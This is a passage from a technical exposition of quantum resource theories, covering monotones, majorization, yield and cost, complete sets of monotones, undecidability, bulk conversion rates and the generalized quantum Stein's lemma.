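Some theories have exact tests that use neither curves nor monotones. Wolfe, Schmid and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Bell*, study pairs of devices on which Alice and Bob each choose a setting and read an outcome. The free operations are local adjustments, which Alice and Bob can coordinate using random numbers they shared in advance. For devices with fixed numbers of settings and outcomes, every free operation is a random mixture of finitely many deterministic ones. To test a conversion, one applies each deterministic operation to the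 first pair and checks whether the second pair is a weighted average of the results. This is a linear program, which computers solve routinely. Running it once in each direction shows whether each resource can be converted into the other.

Such a program is useful when an operator is worried about one particular outcome, but less so for proving that no conversion can get around a cap, because there are infinitely many resources to check. A monotone covers them all at once.

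### How common incomparable pairs are

If Alice's system has only two levels, no pure states are incomparable, and Nielsen notes that comparing entropies then gives the right answer for every conversion. Entropy can fail with three levels because some lists are incomparable, such as (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). With a heat bath, states can be incomparable even with two levels, as the atom showed.

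In *Entangled states are typically incomparable*, Jain, Kwan and Michelen (2024) proved Nielsen's 25-year-old conjecture that almost every pair of pure states is incomparable when the systems are large. They showed that the probability that one random pure state can be converted into another tends to zero as both Alice's and Bob's systems grow. For any single partial sum, each state is equally likely to have the larger one. Conversion requires all the comparisons to come out the same way, and if ℓ of them were independent, this would happen with a probability of only about 2^(−ℓ). But the partial sums of a random state are not independent and vary very little, so the proof compares other functions of the lists, each sensitive to a different part.

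Relying on this for safety would be a mistake. Jain and colleagues also studied the best probability of success when failure is allowed. If one laboratory's system is larger than the other's by a fixed ratio, this probability tends to 1 as the systems grow. In that case, Alice and Bob could carry out most of the forbidden conversions almost every time. When the two systems are the same size, the probability is lower, averaging about 58% in earlier simulations.

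### Capping one monotone

*Is there a finite complete set of monotones in any quantum resource theory?* (Datta, Ganardi and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in the quantum theories it considers, a single monotone can decide every conversion only if, for any two states, at least one can be converted into the other. For mixed entangled states, even a finite set of reasonably well-behaved monotones is not enough. People often look for the one correct measure of a resource, and Gour and colleagues call the assumption behind this search the "total-order fallacy".

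The cap on entropy still holds, except in lucky outcomes, but Alice and Bob cannot reach many of the states within its limit of 1.72 ebits if they start with p. For example, the list (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0) has an entropy of only 1.58 ebits, but its T₃ is ⅓, and the highest T₃ they can be sure of reaching from p is 0.2. An operator who judged the danger by entropy alone would overestimate it by two-thirds, as measured by T₃.

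The overestimate matters when the operator wants to prevent a specific outcome. Suppose q is dangerous and p is useful. To exclude q by limiting entropy, the operator would have to set the limit below 1.5 ebits, which would also forbid p, even though p cannot be converted into q with certainty. A limit of 0.2 on T₃ allows p and excludes q. The choice of monotone should therefore depend on what the operator is trying to prevent. Gour and colleagues make a related point about measurement, that the question of which monotone is right becomes well defined once somebody specifies a task.

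However, the limit on T₃ is enough only if the operator can accept Alice and Bob getting q by chance, which they can do four times out of five. The number of non-zero terms is a monotone that cannot rise even by chance, but limiting it would not stop them from getting q, because p has four such terms and q has three.

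## Constructing monotones and knowing whether there are enough

The tail sums come from Nielsen's theorem, which gives an exact test for whether one pure state of two systems can be converted into another. Few theories have a test that simple, but several ways to construct monotones work in almost any theory. In *Monotones in General Resource Theories*, Gonda and Spekkens collect the common constructions and work out how few assumptions each one requires.

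### Yield and cost

Suppose an operator wants to limit some quantity f, which need not be a monotone. The yield of a resource x is the highest value of f that the agent can reach from x. The cost of x is the lowest value of f among the resources from which the agent could make x:

yield(x) = max {f(w) : x ⪰ w}, cost(x) = min {f(w) : w ⪰ x}.

Yield and cost are both monotones. If x converts into y, then the agent can make from x anything it can make from y, so y's yield is no higher than x's. Anything that converts into x also converts into y, so y's cost is no higher than x's.

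In the fruit example with the stall, the banana count is not a monotone, but its yield is. That yield is 2a + b, because the agent gets the most bananas by swapping every apple. The yield of any other quantity f is also a monotone. It is never below f, since the agent can always do nothing, and every other monotone that is never below f is at least as high as the yield. Capping the yield is therefore the most permissive way to keep f under a given level whatever conversions the agent makes.

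Finding the yield means searching through everything the agent could make, which requires solving the conversion problem. The search is easier if f applies only to a few standard resources. For entanglement, the usual standard is the family of maximally entangled states. The state with M terms has the list (1/M, …, 1/M) and counts as log₂ M ebits.

Nielsen's theorem implies that a pure state converts into the rung with M terms exactly when the state's largest entry is at most 1/M, and that the rung converts into the state exactly when the state has at most M non-zero terms. The largest entry of p = (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) is between 1/3 and 1/2, so the yield of p is log₂ 2, or 1 ebit. All four terms of p are non-zero, so its cost is log₂ 4, or 2 ebits. The state q = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0) also has a yield of 1 ebit, but it has only three non-zero terms, so its cost is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 ebits.

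Alice and Bob would therefore lose out by converting p into standard pairs and back, because p yields one ebit but takes two to make. Any monotone that counts each standard pair as one ebit must give a state a value between the number of ebits it yields and the number needed to make it. The entropy of entanglement is within this range for both states, at 1.72 ebits for p and 1.5 for q.

The figures depend on the choice of ladder. *Second-order asymptotics for source coding, dense coding and pure-state entanglement conversions* (2014) uses every rung, as above. One of Gonda and Spekkens's examples uses only rungs with a whole number of ebits, which leaves out the rung with three terms and raises the cost of q to 2.

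Yield and cost also depend on how exact the result must be. With one ebit, Alice and Bob can make a state that passes a test for being p 80% of the time. If that is good enough, p costs 1 ebit instead of 2. *Single-shot entanglement manipulation of states and channels revisited* (2023) gives efficient ways to compute yield and cost with such an allowance for error, even for many copies of a pure state. For noisy states, *Entanglement cost in practical scenarios* (2009) gives a formula for the number of ebits Alice and Bob need.

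Yield and cost can also compare resources of different kinds. For example, the machine that swaps one of Alice's qubits with one of Bob's has a yield and a cost of 2 ebits, although it is a process and the ladder consists of states.

If the true free operations are too awkward to search, one can search a larger class, such as separable operations instead of LOCC. The results are still monotones, but they may overestimate the yield and underestimate the cost. Gonda and Spekkens also consider an agent that has one extra resource from a chosen set in addition to its free operations. The yield then measures what the agent could reach with that extra resource, and it is also a monotone.

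### Distance from the free states

A second recipe measures how far a state ρ is from the nearest free state:

M(ρ) = min {D(ρ, σ) : σ free}.

The distance D can be any measure of how easy two states are to tell apart, provided that no operation increases it. M is then a monotone, because if σ is the free state nearest to ρ, applying the same free operation to both turns σ into another free state and moves the two no further apart. The state that ρ becomes is therefore at most M(ρ) from a free state.

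*Catalysis in Quantum Information Theory* gives relative entropy as the typical choice of D. For two lists of probabilities a and b, it is

Σ aᵢ log₂(aᵢ/bᵢ),

which is the average evidence, in bits, that one observation gives for a over b when a is correct. (It is not symmetric, so it is a distance only in a loose sense.) For pure states of two systems, the relative entropy to the nearest separable state equals the entropy of entanglement.

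The recipe also works with any other set of states if free operations cannot take a state out of the set. For example, LOCC cannot turn a state with two terms into one with three, so the distance from the set containing states with at most two terms and their mixtures is a monotone. If D is the probability that one state fails a test for being the other, this distance is 0.2 for p and 0.25 for q. These are the values of T₃, so Vidal's tail sums are distances too.

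The minimum can be very hard to find. *Computing quantum discord is NP-complete* (2013) proves that computing the relative entropy of entanglement is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. According to *Entanglement measures for detectability* (2023), the difficulty arises when both Alice's and Bob's systems grow, and the calculation is much more manageable if one system has a fixed size.

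But an operator may not need the exact value. Because M is a minimum, the distance from a resource to any free state is an upper bound on M, so finding one free state close enough to the resource proves that it is within the cap. Similarly, any way of making x gives an upper bound on its cost. It is harder to show that a yield is within a cap, because any one procedure gives only a lower bound, and the operator has to rule out every procedure that would exceed the cap.

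### Robustness to mixing

A third recipe asks how much of some other state one has to mix into ρ before the result is free. The robustness of ρ is the smallest share s for which

sτ + (1 − s)ρ

is free for some state τ. A free operation acts on each part of a mixture separately and leaves the shares alone. If it turns ρ into ρ′ and τ into τ′, then sτ′ + (1 − s)ρ′ is also free, so ρ′ needs no larger a share than ρ did.

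For example, mixing (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 half and half with (|00⟩ − |11⟩)/√2 has the same effect as choosing |00⟩ or |11⟩ at random, which is free. No smaller share is enough, because a separable state passes a test for being a given maximally entangled pair at most half the time. One ebit therefore has a robustness of 0.5. For a pure state with list λ₁, …, λ_d, the robustness is

1 − 1/(√λ₁ + … + √λ_d)²,

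which is about 0.72 for p and 0.66 for q. As *On a gap in the proof of the generalised quantum Stein's lemma* (2022) explains, a logarithm turns robustness into a distance from the free states, with another kind of relative entropy as D. On that scale p is worth 1.85 ebits and q 1.54, both of which lie between yield and cost as they should.

A closely related monotone is the weight, the smallest share of a non-free state that must be mixed with a free state to make ρ. The same argument shows that the weight cannot rise under free operations. Every non-free pure state has weight 1, since a pure state is not a mixture of other states.

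How hard these monotones are to compute depends on the free states. In the theory of coherence, the robustness of a qubit is a simple function of one number in its description. For noisy entangled states, computing the robustness requires a search over the separable states, which is difficult for the same reason as computing the relative entropy.

### Carrying a monotone over from another theory

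We can sometimes build a monotone for one theory from a monotone in another. Suppose a map F takes each resource x in the first theory to a resource F(x) in the second, and F(x) converts into F(y) whenever x converts into y. If m is a monotone in the second theory, then m(F(x)) is a monotone in the first, since x ⪰ y implies F(x) ⪰ F(y), which implies m(F(x)) ≥ m(F(y)).

Nielsen's theorem provides such a map, from entangled pure states to lists of probabilities. Hack, Braun and Gottwald (2022) note in *Majorization requires infinitely many second laws* that majorization began as a tool for studying economic inequality. Economists' measures of inequality also apply to these lists. The Gini coefficient, for example, is 0 when everyone has the same income and rises as incomes become more unequal. If we treat the entries of a list as incomes, the coefficient is 0.3 for p and 0.375 for q. LOCC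 makes lists less even, so for lists of a fixed length, 1 minus the Gini coefficient is an entanglement monotone.

In the theory of asymmetry, the map takes a state to a pair made up of that state and a rotated copy. Free operations give the same result whether they are applied before or after a rotation, so an operation that converts ρ into σ also converts the rotated ρ into the rotated σ. No operation makes two states easier to tell apart, so the distance between a state and its rotated copy is a monotone. For example, a gyroscope that picks out a direction sharply is easy to tell from a slightly rotated copy. Computing this monotone takes one distance calculation and no search.

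### Why a finite set may not be enough

Here are some of these monotones for p and q.

| Monotone | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| Yield, in ebits | 1 | 1 |
| Relative entropy to the separable states, in ebits | 1.72 | 1.5 |
| Robustness | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Cost, in ebits | 2 | 1.585 |
| 1 minus the Gini coefficient | 0.7 | 0.625 |
| T₃ | 0.2 | 0.25 |

On every measure except the last, p scores at least as high as q, yet p cannot be converted into q with certainty. Adding more monotones helps only if they are the right ones. The tail sums are enough for pure entangled states of a given size, but the situation is much worse for states in general.

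Datta and colleagues prove that no finite set of continuous, faithful monotones is complete in a quantum theory that has a free pure state and at least one state that is not free. A monotone is continuous if a small change in the state makes only a small change in its value, and faithful if its value is zero exactly when the state is free. The theorem also assumes, among other things, that mixtures of free states are free. It applies to entanglement, coherence and asymmetry.

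The proof finds a conversion that every monotone in the set would allow but that is impossible. The starting state ρ is noisy and not free, and it has full rank, meaning that no outcome of any measurement on it has zero probability. The target is a pure state that is not free but is extremely close to a free one:

√(1 − ε)|φ⟩ + √ε|φ′⟩,

where |φ⟩ is free and ε is small. Every monotone in the set is above zero for ρ, because it is faithful. As ε shrinks, each one tends to zero for the target, because it is continuous. So for each monotone there is some ε below which the target has the lower value. With finitely many monotones, the smallest of these thresholds is still above zero, and an ε below it satisfies them all at once. With infinitely many, the thresholds could shrink towards zero and leave no ε that works.

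The conversion is impossible because free operations cannot raise a state's weight, and ρ has weight less than 1 while the target has weight exactly 1. The weight of ρ is less than 1 because ρ has full rank, and a full-rank state contains some share of every pure state, including the free one.

A qubit in the theory of coherence shows how this happens. The free states are those with no superposition of |0⟩ and |1⟩. Let ρ be (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 with probability 0.9 and (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2 with probability 0.1, and let the target be √0.99|0⟩ + √0.01|1⟩. A common form of robustness is 0.8 for ρ and about 0.2 for the target, so it does not rule out the conversion. Datta and colleagues use a second monotone, a version of robustness that allows mixing only with states that have the same probabilities of 0 and 1 as the original state. It is 0.8 for ρ and 1 for the target, so the conversion is impossible.

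For single qubits these two monotones form a complete set. This does not contradict the theorem, because the second monotone is not continuous. It equals 1 for every pure state with any coherence and 0 for those with none. A cap on it would be awkward to enforce, because an arbitrarily small error in preparing or measuring a state could switch the monotone's value between 0 and 1.

Datta and colleagues list two other ways around the theorem. One is to use infinitely many monotones, and the other is to let the agent borrow a catalyst, which in some theories reduces the number of monotones needed to one. The theorem also does not apply where no pure state is free. In the theory of nonuniformity, d − 1 partial sums are enough for a system with d levels. Five monotones are enough for a single qubit in contact with a heat bath.

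A complete set of monotones may have to be infinite even for a qubit, which three numbers describe completely. *Catalysis in Quantum Information Theory* explains that a complete set must decide convertibility by a simple rule, that a conversion is possible whenever no monotone rises. A more complicated function of a few monotones can often decide the same question. For example, a standard kind of optimisation can decide whether PPT operations, a class that contains LOCC and is easier to handle, convert one given state into another. Yet the theory of PPT operations has no finite complete set of continuous and faithful monotones.

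### Complete sets with infinitely many members

A complete set of monotones always exists if there is no limit on its size. Datta and colleagues build one by taking every state ν in turn and measuring how far ρ is from the nearest state that ν can reach. Free operations cannot leave the set of states that ν can reach, so the distance from it is a monotone. If ρ converts into σ, none of these distances rises. Conversely, if none rises, the distance for ν = ρ is zero for ρ and so must be zero for σ, which means that ρ can get arbitrarily close to σ. The construction saves no work, because computing the distances already requires knowing what each state can reach.

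Other infinite sets have more practical meaning. Takagi and Regula (2019), in *General Resource Theories in Quantum Mechanics and Beyond*, use a state's performance in games where a player must identify which of several processes acted on it. Hsieh and Gessner (2025), in *Complete Characterisation of State Conversions by Work Extraction*, use energy. Their main monotone concerns the extra work an experimenter could extract after changing a system's energy levels, but average energy also gives a complete set. Each way of assigning energies to the system defines a yield, which is the highest average energy that free operations can give the system from its current state. One state converts into another exactly when its yield is at least as high for every assignment.

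The reason is geometric. If the agent can choose between free operations at random, the states it can reach from ρ form a convex set, with no dents or holes. When σ lies outside this set, a flat surface separates the two, and that surface corresponds to an assignment of energies for which σ has a higher average than anything ρ can reach. (Hsieh and Gessner count an operation as free if free operations come arbitrarily close to it, so that the set includes its own boundary.)

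In the theory of nonuniformity, only d − 1 assignments matter. For each k from 1 to d − 1, one assignment gives k levels one unit of energy each and the rest none. The agent maximizes its yield by moving the k largest probabilities into those levels, so the yield is their sum. The infinite set thus reduces to the partial sums of majorization.

An infinite set of monotones can also be easy to use. Fong and Nava-Kopp treat codes as resources, where a code assigns a symbol to each message and several messages may share a symbol. An agent may freely relabel messages and symbols and discard part of a code. The numbers of symbols that stand for exactly i messages, for every whole number i except 1, form a complete set of monotones, and only finitely many of them are above zero for any given code. A code in which three symbols each stand for two messages can be converted into one with a single such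 symbol, but not into one in which a symbol stands for three messages.

Hack and colleagues require every monotone in a set to change whenever a conversion is irreversible, as entropy does. By this standard, even majorization needs infinitely many monotones when there are three or more outcomes, though entropy alone is enough for two. The partial sums don't meet the standard. In the theory of nonuniformity, for example, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) converts irreversibly into (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), but the largest entry, which is the first partial sum, stays at 0.5. A meter meant to record every irreversible loss needs monotones that meet this standard, but a cap only needs a quantity that never rises.

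### When one monotone is enough

A single monotone can be complete only if every pair of states is comparable. Datta and colleagues also prove the converse for quantum theories, where the distance from the free states is a complete monotone if every pair of states is comparable.

To see why, suppose ρ is further than σ from the free states. Then σ cannot convert into ρ, and since the two are comparable, ρ must convert into σ. If they are equally far away and not free, mixing σ with a tiny amount of its nearest free state gives a state closer to the free states than ρ is. So ρ converts into this mixture, which can be as close to σ as one likes.

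In such theories, all pure states must convert into one another, so either all pure states are free or none are. For a single qubit, the free states must form a ball around the completely mixed state, and all that matters about any other state is its distance from the centre. Datta and colleagues left open whether any theory of this kind exists for systems with three or more levels.

Outside quantum theory, there may be no single complete monotone even when any two resources are comparable. Fong and Nava-Kopp state that, in general, the order must embed in the real numbers for one to exist. Suppose each resource has two grades, each of which can be any real number, and a higher first grade always wins, with the second used only to break ties. Any two resources are comparable, but no single monotone is complete. It would need a separate interval of values for each of the uncountably many first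 grades, and the number line has room for only countably many. This problem does not arise if the resources come in whole units, as coins and apples do.

### When no algorithm can find a complete set

Besides knowing whether a complete set of monotones exists, an operator would like a procedure that derives monotones from a list of free operations. Scandi and Surace (2021), in *Undecidability in resource theory*, prove that no procedure can do this for every list.

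They start from a puzzle known as the Post correspondence problem. A player has several types of domino, each with a string of 0s and 1s on the top half and another on the bottom, and an unlimited supply of each type. The aim is to lay some of them in a row so that the top halves spell the same string as the bottom halves. Take these three types:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 01 | 110 |
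| Bottom | 100 | 00 | 11 |

Laying types 3, 2, 3 and 1 in that order spells 110011100 on both halves. For some other sets of dominoes, no row of any length works. The problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer for every set.

Scandi and Surace translate the dominoes into operations on a four-level quantum system. They choose two rotations, A for 0 and B for 1, so that different strings always give different overall rotations. Each type of domino gives two kinds of free operation. One performs the rotations for its top string, and the other undoes the rotations for its bottom string. Both also rotate a separate part of the system to record which domino the agent used, and add as much noise as the agent chooses.

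The question is whether the agent can combine these operations to add noise without any overall rotation. The rotations cancel only if the agent performs the top strings of a row of dominoes, then undoes the bottom strings of the same row, and the combined top and bottom strings are the same. An algorithm that could always answer the question would therefore solve the domino puzzle, which is impossible.

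From this they conclude that it is also undecidable whether a list of free operations can convert one given state into another. Wolf, Cubitt and Perez-Garcia (2011) had already proved a slightly stronger version in *Are problems in Quantum Information Theory (un)decidable?* Even with only two operations on a five-level system, no algorithm can always tell whether some sequence of them will give the system more than, say, a 50% chance of passing a test for a chosen pure state.

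No algorithm can turn every list of operations into a complete set of monotones, together with a way to check whether any of them rises between two given states. Such a check would decide whether one state converts into the other, which no algorithm can always do. A complete set exists for every list, but there is no general method for finding a usable one. There is also no algorithm that can always tell whether adding an operation to a list makes a new conversion possible, so an operator who gives an agent a new tool may be unable to tell whether it allows new conversions.

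These theorems concern methods that must work for every list. Particular lists may be easy, and majorization is an example. Wolf and colleagues also show that many questions become decidable once the number of steps has a fixed limit, because they reduce to finitely many equations and inequalities between real numbers. An operator who limits an agent to 50 steps could in principle check every sequence. But even two available operations give about 10¹⁵ sequences of that length, so a decidable question may still be impractical to answer.

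Decidability also depends on the form of the question. *(Un)decidable Problems about Reachability of Quantum Systems* (2014) studies four kinds of question about whether a system reaches a specified set of states. All four are undecidable in general, but three become decidable if the set is described without negation. Scandi and Surace left open whether LOCC, a much more natural theory than theirs, contains an undecidable problem.

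An operator who wants only a cap can avoid the difficulty, because proving that a quantity is a monotone does not require knowing which conversions are possible. The operator can prove it by showing that no single operation on the list can raise the quantity, whatever the agent holds at the time, because then no sequence of operations can raise it either. In the domino theory, the distance from the completely mixed state is a monotone because rotations leave it unchanged and noise reduces it. A cap on that distance holds for every set of dominoes, whether or not anyone can solve the puzzle.

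## Conversion rates in bulk and the search for a single governing quantity

Alice and Bob cannot use LOCC to convert a single copy of either entangled state, p or q, into the other with certainty. In bulk, they can turn each copy of p into about 1.15 copies of q, then convert those back into p with hardly any loss. Incomparable resources often become comparable in bulk, which has encouraged physicists to look for a single quantity, like entropy in thermodynamics, that determines every bulk conversion. If a theory had such a quantity, an operator would know which one to cap, and the cap would rule out no more than necessary.

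### Conversion rates and reversible theories

The conversion rate R(x → y) is the number of copies of y that an agent can get per copy of x when it converts very many copies together. The result may be imperfect, but its error, measured over the whole batch, must shrink to zero as the number of copies grows. In the limit, no measurement can tell the batch from a perfect one better than guessing.

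This allowance changes the rates substantially. Take a pair with the list (0.8, 0.2). The largest entry for *n* copies is 0.8ⁿ, so by Nielsen's theorem they yield only about 0.32*n* ebits if the result must be exact and certain. The copies have 2ⁿ terms, so making them exactly takes *n* ebits. If a vanishing error is allowed, both amounts become about 0.72*n* ebits, where 0.72 is the entropy of one copy.

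In 1996, Bennett and colleagues found how to extract the ebits. Alice counts how many of her qubits are 1 without learning which ones. With 1,000 copies, the count is usually near 200. All terms with 200 ones have equal weight, so a count of 200 leaves a maximally entangled state with one term for each way of placing 200 ones among 1,000 positions. This state is equivalent to about 717 ebits. To make copies from ebits, Alice first prepares both halves of every copy locally. Nearly all the weight is on sequences with close to 200 ones, so she can compress Bob's half into somewhat more than 722 qubits and teleport them, using one ebit for each. The overhead per copy becomes negligible as the number of copies grows.

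The rate between any two entangled pure states is therefore the ratio of their entropies. From p to q it is 1.72/1.5, or about 1.15, and from q to p it is about 0.87. Lami and Regula (2021), in *No second law of entanglement manipulation after all*, call two states reversibly interconvertible if the two rates multiply to 1, as they do here. A theory is reversible if the product is 1 for every pair of resources that are not free. If all rates are finite, the product cannot exceed 1, because otherwise an agent could convert back and forth and multiply its stock without limit. Carnot used the same kind of argument about heat engines.

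### A formula for the best rate

Pure entangled states have one governing quantity, but most theories have many monotones that disagree. Fritz shows in *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids* how to get a rate from all of them together. The formula uses additive monotones, whose value on two resources held together is the sum of their separate values:

R(x → y) = min f(x)/f(y),

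where f ranges over every additive monotone that is not zero on y. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, since no single f need attain it.)

The easier half of the proof shows that every additive monotone f limits the rate. If *n* copies of x convert into *m* copies of y, then *n*f(x) ≥ *m*f(y), so the rate *m*/*n* is at most f(x)/f(y). The harder half shows that these are the only limits. If a rate is out of reach, a separating surface like the one in Hsieh and Gessner's argument gives an additive monotone that rules it out.

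The formula holds for what Fritz calls the regularized rate, which lets the agent convert many copies together and use up a seed, a stock of some generally useful resource that becomes negligible per copy. Seeds also make catalysts unnecessary, because a catalyst that helps convert one copy can be reused for the next, so a large batch needs only a negligible amount of catalyst per copy. The theorem assumes that the agent can discard x and y without using up anything else, and that enough copies of some one resource can make up for the lack of any other.

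Suppose one fruit stall gives two bananas for an apple and another gives an apple for three bananas. The additive monotones are then the price lists on which an apple is worth between two and three bananas. The smallest ratio of apple price to banana price is 2, so an apple converts to bananas at a rate of 2. The smallest ratio of banana price to apple price is 1/3, so a banana converts to apples at a rate of 1/3. A round trip starting with apples therefore returns only two-thirds of them. If the second stall lowers its price to two bananas, the remaining price lists differ only in their unit of currency, and a round trip loses nothing. In Fritz's setting, conversion between two resources is reversible exactly when all additive monotones give the same ratio between the two resources' values.

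Fritz's theory, however, covers only exact conversions and does not yet allow for small errors. For the pair (0.8, 0.2), the logarithm of the number of terms is 1, and minus the logarithm of the largest entry is 0.32. Both are additive monotones, and they equal the pair's exact cost and yield in ebits. The entropy, 0.72, is a third additive monotone and lies between them. If a vanishing error is allowed, the first two become irrelevant, because Alice and Bob can ignore the many terms that have almost no weight and the few that are unusually heavy. The entropy is therefore the single governing quantity for pure states only when they are converted in bulk and a vanishing error is allowed.

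### Entropy from an order

Thermodynamics is the model for those seeking a single governing quantity. In *The Physics and Mathematics of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Lieb and Yngvason (1999) derive entropy from a convertibility preorder, without first assuming anything about heat, temperature or molecules. In their theory, one equilibrium state converts into another if some process, however violent, can bring about the change using any equipment, provided that the equipment ends as it began and the only other effect is that a weight has risen or fallen.

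Lieb and Yngvason's summary, *The Mathematical Structure of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, lists six axioms. The first three are the usual rules for convertibility in any resource theory, and the fourth adds that a conversion possible at one scale is possible at any other. The fifth lets an experimenter divide a system into parts and recombine them without loss. The sixth is that a grain of dust cannot make an impossible conversion possible.

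Together these axioms rule out useful catalysts. Suppose a catalyst Z helps convert X into Y. Half of Z can then help convert half of X, and then the other half, so half the catalyst is enough. Repeating the argument makes the catalyst arbitrarily small, and by the sixth axiom a catalyst that small makes no difference.

Entropy is then defined by comparing each state with mixtures of two reference states. For example, a kilogram of copper at 300 kelvins can be assigned an entropy of 0, and a kilogram at 400 kelvins an entropy of 1. If an ideal engine runs between half a kilogram at each temperature until the halves are equally warm, both end at about 346 kelvins, and the engine has raised a weight. Lowering the weight can drive the engine backwards and restore the original temperatures. Because this conversion works both ways and half the copper started at 400 kelvins, a kilogram at about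 346 kelvins has an entropy of 0.5. Pressing the halves together instead would bring both to 350 kelvins without doing any work, and the change could not be reversed.

In general there are two numbers to find, the largest share of hot copper in a mixture that converts into the state, and the smallest share in a mixture that the state converts into. They resemble the cost and yield of an entangled state, and nothing in the six axioms makes them equal. For that, Lieb and Yngvason need the comparison hypothesis, which is that of any two states of the same system, at least one converts into the other. If there were a gap between the two numbers, the state would be incomparable with every mixture in the gap. Once the gap has closed, entropy is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, and a conversion between comparable states is possible exactly when entropy does not fall. (The monotone, in the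 sense used here, is therefore minus the entropy.)

The hypothesis is not obvious, and it fails between lead and gold, for example, because neither converts into the other. Earlier theories mostly assumed it within each class of substances. Lieb and Yngvason instead derive it by adding axioms about pressure and thermal contact, for 15 axioms in total. *Bluff your way in the second law of thermodynamics*, a critical review, counts this as real progress for anyone who finds the hypothesis physically plausible.

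The axioms also require systems that can be freely scaled up and divided. Lieb and Yngvason exclude single atoms and stars for this reason, and *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) adds that strongly correlated systems may satisfy the scaling rules only approximately, as they become large. Entropy governs which conversions are possible when all states of the same composition are comparable and adding or removing a small amount of anything doesn't affect the result. An operator cannot assume that either condition holds in another resource theory.

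### A proposed second law for entanglement

In 2001, Vidal and Cirac found a noisy entangled state that, unlike pure ones, takes more ebits to make by LOCC than LOCC can recover from it, even in bulk. Plenio asked in 2005 whether a larger class of free operations might make entanglement reversible, and in 2008 Brandão and Plenio proposed one.

They counted an operation on *n* copies as free if it creates no entanglement from an unentangled state, or creates an amount that tends to zero as *n* grows. They measured this amount by generalized robustness, the form of robustness in which the state mixed in may itself be entangled.

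They argued that under these operations a single number, the regularized relative entropy of entanglement, determines every rate. It is the distance from *n* copies of a state to the nearest separable state, divided by *n*, in the limit of large *n*. Averaging is necessary because two copies of a noisy state can be less than twice as far from the separable states as one copy is. The rate from one entangled state to another would then be the ratio of their regularized values, just as the rate between pure states is the ratio of their entropies.

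The argument depended on a theorem about detecting fakes, the generalized quantum Stein's lemma. Lami (2024), in *A solution of the generalised quantum Stein's lemma*, describes a buyer whose device should produce *n* copies of an entangled state ρ. The device may be faulty or built by a cheat, and may instead produce a state with no entanglement between Alice's side and Bob's. The buyer wants a test that rarely rejects genuine copies and hardly ever accepts a fake. With the best test, the chance that the most convincing fake passes falls roughly as 2^(−*n*E), and by the lemma, E is the regularized relative entropy of entanglement of ρ. For ebits, E is 1, since an unentangled state can pass a test for *n* ebits with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ.

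A good test also gives a way to extract ebits. Imagine a machine that tests its input, produces *n*E ebits if the input passes, and otherwise produces a suitably chosen unentangled state. Genuine copies of ρ almost always pass, so they yield E ebits each. A fake passes so rarely that the share of ebits in the output, averaged over both results, is too small to make that output entangled. The machine therefore creates no entanglement from unentangled inputs and counts as free, although Alice and Bob could not build it with LOCC.

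Brandão and Plenio had separately shown that, with the leak, making ρ takes a number of ebits equal to its regularized relative entropy. If the lemma is true, the same number can be extracted from ρ, so entanglement is reversible.

### The gap and the new proofs

*On a gap in the proof of the generalised quantum Stein's lemma*, first posted in May 2022 with Brandão and Plenio among its authors, reported that their proof of the lemma was wrong. Several later papers date the discovery to 2023. One of the authors had noticed a mistake in a newer paper that borrowed the method and traced it back to the original proof.

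The lemma is hard to prove because a cheat need not make the *n* fakes independently. Alice's particles may be entangled with one another, for instance, as long as they are not entangled with Bob's. The original proof used the fact that the order of the copies does not matter, which makes almost all of them behave as if they were nearly independent. It then assumed, wrongly, that this approximation hardly changes the relative entropy. The lemma might still have been true. The proof of the cost survived, as did the proof that no test can do better than the lemma states, but there was no longer a proof that any test does that well. The reversibility of entanglement and of quantum resources in general was again an open question, though a different proof established it for coherence.

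Yamasaki and Kuroiwa (2024) made a first attempt at a repair in *Generalized quantum Stein's lemma*, which gave a new proof based on recent bounds on how fast relative entropy can change. After others found a problem with those bounds, they added a note withdrawing their claim that the proof was complete.

Two proofs that avoid the gap followed in August 2024. Hayashi and Yamasaki (2024) give one of them, a proof by contradiction, in *Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma and Second Law of Quantum Resource Theories*. They assume that the best test is worse than the lemma states. They then take the fake that is hardest to detect and the free state nearest to the genuine copies, mix them with a third free state, and use the mixture to construct a free state nearer than the nearest one, which is impossible. The proof requires only that mixtures and combinations of free states are free, that the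 set of free states includes its boundary, and that some free state has full rank, so it covers coherence, athermality and magic as well as entanglement.

Lami instead blurs a fake, adding noise that spreads it over similar arrangements of the copies. Blurring is enough for ordinary probabilities, but for quantum states the proof also translates the *n* systems into a single system like a beam of light, where blurring corresponds to losing some photons. The proof needs two more assumptions than Hayashi and Yamasaki's, about discarding and reordering copies, but most theories of interest satisfy them.

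In 2025 two groups extended the lemma to classical-quantum channels, which are devices with a classical input and a quantum output. Such a channel is like a box with several buttons, each of which emits a particular quantum state. Hayashi and Yamasaki's 2024 paper already covered these channels, but it averaged the error over the buttons. A box with 1,000 buttons that is completely wrong for one of them has an average error of only 0.1%, even though a user may choose to press that button. *Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma for Classical-Quantum Dynamical Resources* (Hayashi and Yamasaki, 2025) uses the error for the worst button and still shows that a single quantity determines every rate. Bergh, Datta and Khaitan independently reached a similar result in the same month, with one extra assumption, in *Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma and Reversibility of Quantum Resource Theories* (2025).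 Both papers leave open the case of channels whose inputs are also quantum.

### A state that returns less than it costs

Before the gap came to light, Lami and Regula had already proved that entanglement is irreversible if the free operations may create no entanglement at all. Their example is a state of two three-level particles, ω₃, which is an even mixture of

(|11⟩ − |22⟩)/√2 and (|11⟩ + |22⟩ − 2|33⟩)/√6.

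Measuring both particles of ω₃ gives matching results, but the pair never passes a test for the maximally entangled state (|11⟩ + |22⟩ + |33⟩)/√3. In bulk, each copy of ω₃ takes 1 ebit to make and yields only log₂(3/2), or about 0.585, ebits when converted back. Someone who makes 1,000 copies and converts them back loses about 415 ebits.

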